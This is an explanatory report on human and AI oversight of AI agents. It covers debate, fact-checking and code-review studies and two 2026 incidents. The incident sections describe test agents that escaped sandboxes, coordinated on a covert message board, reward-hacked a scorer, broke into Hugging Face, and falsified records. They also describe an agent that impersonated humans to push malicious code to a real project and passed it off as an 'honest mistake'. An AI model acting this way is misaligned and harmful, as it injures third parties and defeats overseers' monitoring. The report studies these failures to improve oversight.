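Other experiments show that the effect of debate depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and weaker models answered the questions before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although a drop of that size could be chance. Panels of up to seven AI judges brought no significant improvement, so adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much.

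A less adversarial format may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but was worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. Perhaps stronger judges can learn something from the conflict in a debate, while weaker ones find it confusing.

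Debate may be more useful in training than as a way to settle individual questions. A model rewarded by an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, using the correct answers only for measurement. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then largely held up.

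That two-point improvement recovered about 45% of the shortfall against training with an answer key. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training. As a mild test of hostility, Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model to give wrong answers, and training still raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. Letting the model reply to the critic partly compensated for a weaker judge.

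The research group Arcadia Alignment found a similar benefit without training anything. It generated many answers to each question and selected the ones a weak judge rated highest. On a set of programming questions, selecting more aggressively made the chosen answers less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. A further reply from the model helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so these differences between subjects could easily change with a larger sample.

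The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs at Google DeepMind, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was wrong. Limiting objections to 150 words solved the problem, but a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

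Their judge and model also both came from Google's Gemini family, and every problem had one correct answer. A person supervising a much more capable model on a question of judgement may fail in different ways. People may also have strengths that AI judges lack, since debate did improve the accuracy of human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

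## How well people check the work of AI

Google DeepMind has tested how well people do a small, common oversight task, deciding whether a sentence written by AI is true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, and used labels from high-quality raters as the correct verdicts. They then had 475 people recruited online check the sentences using the web. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

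People could still improve on the AI because its verdicts were more often wrong when they varied between runs. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. For 280 sentences, confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was correct on 60.5% of these, and the human majority on 71.3%. When people decided those 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. This added only about 30 correct verdicts, but people had to check just one sentence in seven. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set.

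### Help that people rely on too much

The researchers also showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work, to see what would help with the 280 uncertain sentences. The table compares some of these groups with raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
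| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and the verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of assistance that made raters significantly more accurate overall, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters, but they lost that advantage when it was wrong. This automation bias appeared despite several on-screen warnings that the AI could mislead raters.

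Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes from people who saw the evidence gave the best result, 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters scored 82.7% without help, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. If the furniture retailer gave its engineer an AI reviewer, it would have to keep checking whether the reviewer still helped her.

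A larger study suggests that Google's result may be hard to repeat. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, including Jain, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Votes by three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. At least one of the two was right on 78% of the questions, so combining them could have improved accuracy substantially. But the 260 set-ups for choosing between the human and AI answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone.

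AI assistance also seemed to make people less accurate where their judgement was most useful. Some raters saw three possible answers from the AI, in random order, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, human accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed the problem. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 81.2% with help and 89.7% without. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the difference.

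### Becoming surer of wrong answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects people who know an AI's answer before they check it. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers.

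On average, the conversations raised the odds people gave to the model's answer about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and found no significant overall benefit.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research questions written by GPT-4. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers did no better than if they had simply accepted them.

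The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer. The retailer's engineer could make the same mistake. If her agent gives six reasons why an update is safe and she confirms the first five, she may trust the sixth without checking it.

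These results are evidence against having an AI reviewer open with a verdict and then defend it. Letting the engineer form her own view first would probably be safer, and Shi and colleagues propose testing assistance in which people record a judgement before they see any advice. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models. Deferring to a newer model that is right more often would work better on average, though its remaining mistakes might be harder to notice.

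### Approval fatigue

The people in these experiments judged one question at a time, but an engineer may get hundreds of requests from an agent in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic later reported a figure of 97%.

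Fatigue is only part of the problem. Many prompts also give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a user may have to approve a script without seeing what it does, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts work.

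People who write their own rules for an AI agent may still approve actions that go beyond its task. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent could take alone and which it had to ask about. The agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

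Many people avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, often one so broad that it covered almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users don't necessarily trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving.

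Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users. They let Claude Code run without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. These users were presumably paying some attention, but interruptions are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

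### What an AI check catches

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands shown to them. An automated AI check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the check allowed. Letting either one veto a command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% that the check stopped alone.

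Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

The automated check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The engineer has an advantage because she knows what she meant. She could leave routine commands to an automated check and save her attention for actions that depend on her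 intentions, provided the check can identify those actions.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

When an AI agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change, others can check it for mistakes before it joins the main code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in reviewing only about 16%.

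Human-written code often goes without review too, so those figures are less bad than they sound. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to AI tools, compared with under 2% on human-written work. Some people may also have read changes without commenting.

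Review of agents' code may have become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But often the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had asked for it. Whether agents' code is independently reviewed more often than people's depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

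Reviewers don't necessarily become more careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the link with experience remained after accounting for the date and the size of the change, though only 65% of reviewers showed it.

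These reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which changes were safe to accept, and we can't tell which from an approval rate. There is also evidence of people working harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### What European law requires

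Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand what the systems can and can't do. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Awareness may not help much, since Google's raters still relied too heavily on the AI despite repeated warnings, and Recchia's freelancers knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong.

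The requirement doesn't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The trade association Leaseurope gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. An agent that updates a furniture shop would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

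Article 14 also sets no minimum for the share of mistakes an overseer must catch. A hospital or bank could give a trained overseer a stop button and still not know whether she notices one error in ten or nine in ten. It could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test error, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements may matter more than awareness if poor checking results mostly from poor working conditions.

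### Poor conditions or limited ability

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes poor checking to the conditions users work under. It argues that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and the amount of work they complete, and neglect decades of research on designing systems around human needs. Users have to pursue their own goals while assessing each of the agent's actions and foreseeing its consequences.

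The experiments give this argument considerable support. Google's raters improved with practice and with the right kind of help. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the same 48 questions using the web but no AI. Two of them got about 90% and 88% right, beating all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was tiny and averaged only 73%, but these two showed that a person could find most of the answers. People can also hold firm under pressure. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, one software maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent.

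People would still miss a lot under better conditions. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect, so more frequent breaks would not have brought them close to the automated check's 89%. Money didn't reliably help either. In the second part of Recchia's freelance study, people could earn $15 for each correct answer, yet doing research still made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Careful checking also takes a lot of time. An engineer who spent 20 minutes on each of an agent's decisions could examine about 24 in an eight-hour day.

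These experiments leave open whether human ability has a fixed limit. The testers were not protecting their own code, and most of the raters were not experts in what they were judging, so the results may understate what people can do. But researchers could only score judgements on questions whose answers someone already knew, so they haven't tested how people do on work that no expert can judge.

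## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the online AI library. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were responsible. Its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct what staff knew and decided at each stage.

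The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task contains a short piece of hidden data, called a flag, which an agent retrieves to prove that its attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and intended them to work separately. It had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

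### Three early warnings

The behaviour behind the break-in first appeared in training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to finish it, and tried without success to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the same service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents came across such notes and wrote their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

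An internal team noticed some of this in late May, including the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say in its account what the team did with the information.

The second warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the software service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. They could see agents using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

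This was probably the best chance anyone had to prevent the break-in, and OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an attack can look like a sign that the test is working. The furniture retailer's engineer would be alarmed to find her agent probing the company network, but someone supervising a hacking test expects attacks and has to notice when the agent has chosen the wrong target.

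Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of the service. This time the responders took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes in, and reported a flaw to the software's developer on 6 July. They then built a fresh copy of the service, which happened to erase the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

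According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of this response were not aware of the message board or its significance. Other responders had identified the message board only eight days earlier. As far as the leaders knew, they had a compromised piece of software, and they repaired it. The agents found another way out within a day. If the leaders had known that agents had been sharing ways around the rules since May, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for one.

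### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and by that evening they had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board. By the end of 13 July, they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A person could not have kept up with the board as it grew, and the investigators found many messages hard to interpret even afterwards.

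On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July, agents got into the company's live systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run commands on 41 servers and taken passwords and digital keys, a limited amount of private data, and four private collections of source code.

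OpenAI's staff knew none of this. The company had monitors that read agents' chains of thought during many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. The attack weakened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as its main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. If so, luck did more than OpenAI's supervision to limit the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

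Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to an answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned another attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, although OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did so.

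On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which made it likely that the two companies were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models involved, but six days later it found another version still running.

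Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for 8 to 19 July, when no alert reached anyone who could connect it to the attack. But inadequate monitoring doesn't explain what happened on 27 June, when the alert worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, yet the test continued.

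### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a high reward.

The reward matters because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. When OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the research model, it found that this kind of cheating had increased during training. The graders had checked whether the answer was right but not how the agent got it.

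Unsolvable tasks gave the agents more reason to cheat, since the only alternative was to fail. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, because it's often hard to tell in advance whether a particular flaw is usable.

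The third cause OpenAI gives is persistence. It had let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and they rarely gave up. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to end up on the message board. Persistence is hard to separate from difficulty, since an agent with an easy task finishes before it has done much reasoning. But both point to the same gap in the set-up, which did not reward agents for reporting that a task was broken and stopping.

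Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't trust this shortcut because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags for full marks.

METR therefore thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most evidently had both aims. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

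The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams using an official tool, and believes this led agents without the tool to improvise. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

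A few agents refused. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be manipulative, so it asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it. METR found that ethical doubts like these rarely limited what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that it had no user to notify. OpenAI could give agents a way to report problems, but this evidence suggests it couldn't rely on them to use it.

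Many agents wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The UK AI Security Institute worries that future models may stop writing down their reasoning. These agents wrote theirs in fairly plain English, but nobody was reading it.

### Tests without safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tried its usual safeguards on records of the agents' behaviour and on new runs of the same test. The table shows OpenAI's findings, except for the last column, which is a judgement based on how each safeguard works.

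| Safeguard | OpenAI's finding | Would it have spoiled the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous cyber requests | They would have flagged the test's high-risk work as unsafe | Yes, because the test consists of such work |
| The instructions and tool set-up used in its products | Attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold | Possibly, if agents also became more cautious within the task |
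| A second model that reviews risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined | Only if it also blocked legitimate steps |
| Monitors that read the chain of thought | They would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | No, because they only watch and raise alarms |

Measuring a model's full ability requires switching off the filters, but not necessarily the other three safeguards. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the agent's score, so OpenAI could have used one and still measured the model's full ability. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in these tests.

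The results also mean that the test wasn't a good guide to how OpenAI's products behave. If different instructions can cut attempts to compromise other systems by a factor of 100, then the agents in the test were far more dangerous than the same model would be when used by a customer. That is partly reassuring, but it also means that a developer may run its models in their most dangerous form before anyone outside has used them, so it is odd to have fewer monitors during testing.

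OpenAI's findings benefit from hindsight, because it improved its monitors' ability to recognise this incident's behaviour before reviewing the records. It also calls some of the results preliminary. A monitor that has learned from one attack may do worse on the next. The agents might also have behaved differently if a reviewer had been in their way, since METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, though rarely about hiding from people. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and a page to the security team more than a day before the break-in would have reached people who, two weeks earlier, had thought it unnecessary to stop a similar run.

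### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and was unusually open with them, letting them read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. The investigators began with about 285, and OpenAI brought them back twice to give them more data after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

Three investigators worked on site for six days. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they lost nothing important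 to their conclusions except where they note it.

The best-checked part of the story concerns the agents. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and had no remit to confirm it. What staff saw in May, the advice on 27 June and the reasoning behind the restart on 7 July are known only from OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR's report partly fills that gap. According to the report, the instructions allowed only one intended route to each flag and included a warning that other approaches would fail.

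Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The three investigators couldn't have read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change under a misleading description, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

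The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents in the attack had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was small and obvious. The main findings probably still hold, because the message board and the transcripts are separate records that largely agree. The finer counts, such as how many agents had a particular motive, are less reliable.

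A later benchmark measured how well AI models do this kind of investigation by themselves. It used records from another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a little-known German wiki. Human researchers had written a report about that board. Twelve AI models received the records without the report and had up to two hours to work out what had happened. An AI grader then compared their accounts with 38 findings from the researchers' report.

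The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 51.5% on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%. Coverage of the human findings made up 70% of the score, and the quality of the opening summary made up the rest. The best AI investigator therefore found very roughly half of what people had found. The models had to keep their reports to about 3,000 words, much shorter than the human report. A longer limit raised scores by about three percentage points on average, so the length limit seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall.

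OpenAI's models were much worse than other models at suggesting that the agents came from an AI company. This held even when the benchmark's creators changed the records to point to Anthropic, so a bias toward protecting OpenAI probably doesn't explain it. The weakness still matters in an investigation, because finding out whose agents they are is one of the first things a victim needs to do. The benchmark also gave the models a fixed set of records, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice that its records were incomplete and ask for more, as METR's team had to.

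### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also judged that Astra, a model then in development, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy committed it to pause. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

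OpenAI also isolated its sandboxes more thoroughly and began reducing internet access across its research systems. It is training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors must now read the chain of thought in all training and testing that involves tools.

The change most relevant to 27 June is a new rule for the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, a run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Pausing by default should help when responders are unsure. It would help less if they were confident and wrong, or if the monitor rated a serious alert as minor.

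The new arrangements partly failed on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. It was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, but had found a gap in the network controls. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held, as the monitors flagged the agent within minutes. In July, more than eleven days had passed between agents reaching the internet and the alert that exposed them.

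Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for five times the 30 minutes allowed after a severe alert. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident as insufficient. The sandbox and the shutdown were insufficient, but detection had improved greatly.

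OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and had people attack the system to look for other gaps. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A 35-second halt through Control Room could have prevented most of the delay in September. Such a halt would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff on call had decided that the test could continue.

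## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, agents in a British government test began targeting real people on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was running the test, noticed on 28 July. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to escape their sandboxes to get online.

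AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents worked on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. It switched off the cyber safeguards, and it allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools.

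Most runs went as planned, but in 10 of them AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to show that they never would. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during a single long effort.

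### The attempt on a real software project

That agent had to break into a small test network. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, reports that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. The agent tried permitted methods first and failed. It then decided that a GitHub project was a way into the network. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

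The agent submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. It also wrote to the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, and pretended to be human. An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent responded by using another fake account to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent explained the problem away as an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to put the malicious code back.

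A maintainer refused the change. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code could have reached anyone who installed the software. The furniture retailer's engineer relies on components like this one, and she would have had no part in deciding whether it was safe.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, in earlier incidents or its own tests. It judged the agent less harshly for exceeding its task, because the faulty instructions had made it very difficult or impossible to succeed by permitted means.

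In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the agent tried the forbidden route anyway, XenoSpectrum reports. This did no harm because the designers had meant to allow that route, but that information wasn't available to the agents. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents took unsanctioned actions even with the right instructions.

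AISI had never told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, holds the people who set up such tests responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, and testers also want to know whether an agent can tell that network from a stranger's project.

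Some agents also helped each other, although AISI was assessing them independently. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a much larger scale.

### Three days, then one hour

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change on GitHub. They rightly declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. By contrast, responders at OpenAI had let a similar test continue on 27 June after seeing agents attack the company's own systems.

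They had no view of the agents before the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for up to three days. According to Anthropic, nobody stopped the agent in the worst case, and it was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. The alert came from monitoring meant to protect AISI's systems in general, and an agent whose traffic looked ordinary might have gone unnoticed for longer.

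Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this incident with those at AI companies and told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks AISI's experiment was reasonable practice but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

AISI says its investigations have found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. But it writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, "resting on human ...". Experiments on how well people check AI's work give little reason to count on such vigilance. This maintainer also had advantages that the retailer's engineer lacks when she approves her own agent's work. The code came from a stranger, someone else had examined it and raised the alarm, and the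 project lost little by refusing it. A tired maintainer of a project that nobody else watches might have accepted it.

AISI also admits a planning mistake. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original decision may well have been right. The retailer's engineer could easily make the same mistake. She lets her agent go online to fetch components. Each time she switches to a better model, the agent can do more with the same permission, but her settings don't change, so nothing reminds her to reconsider it.

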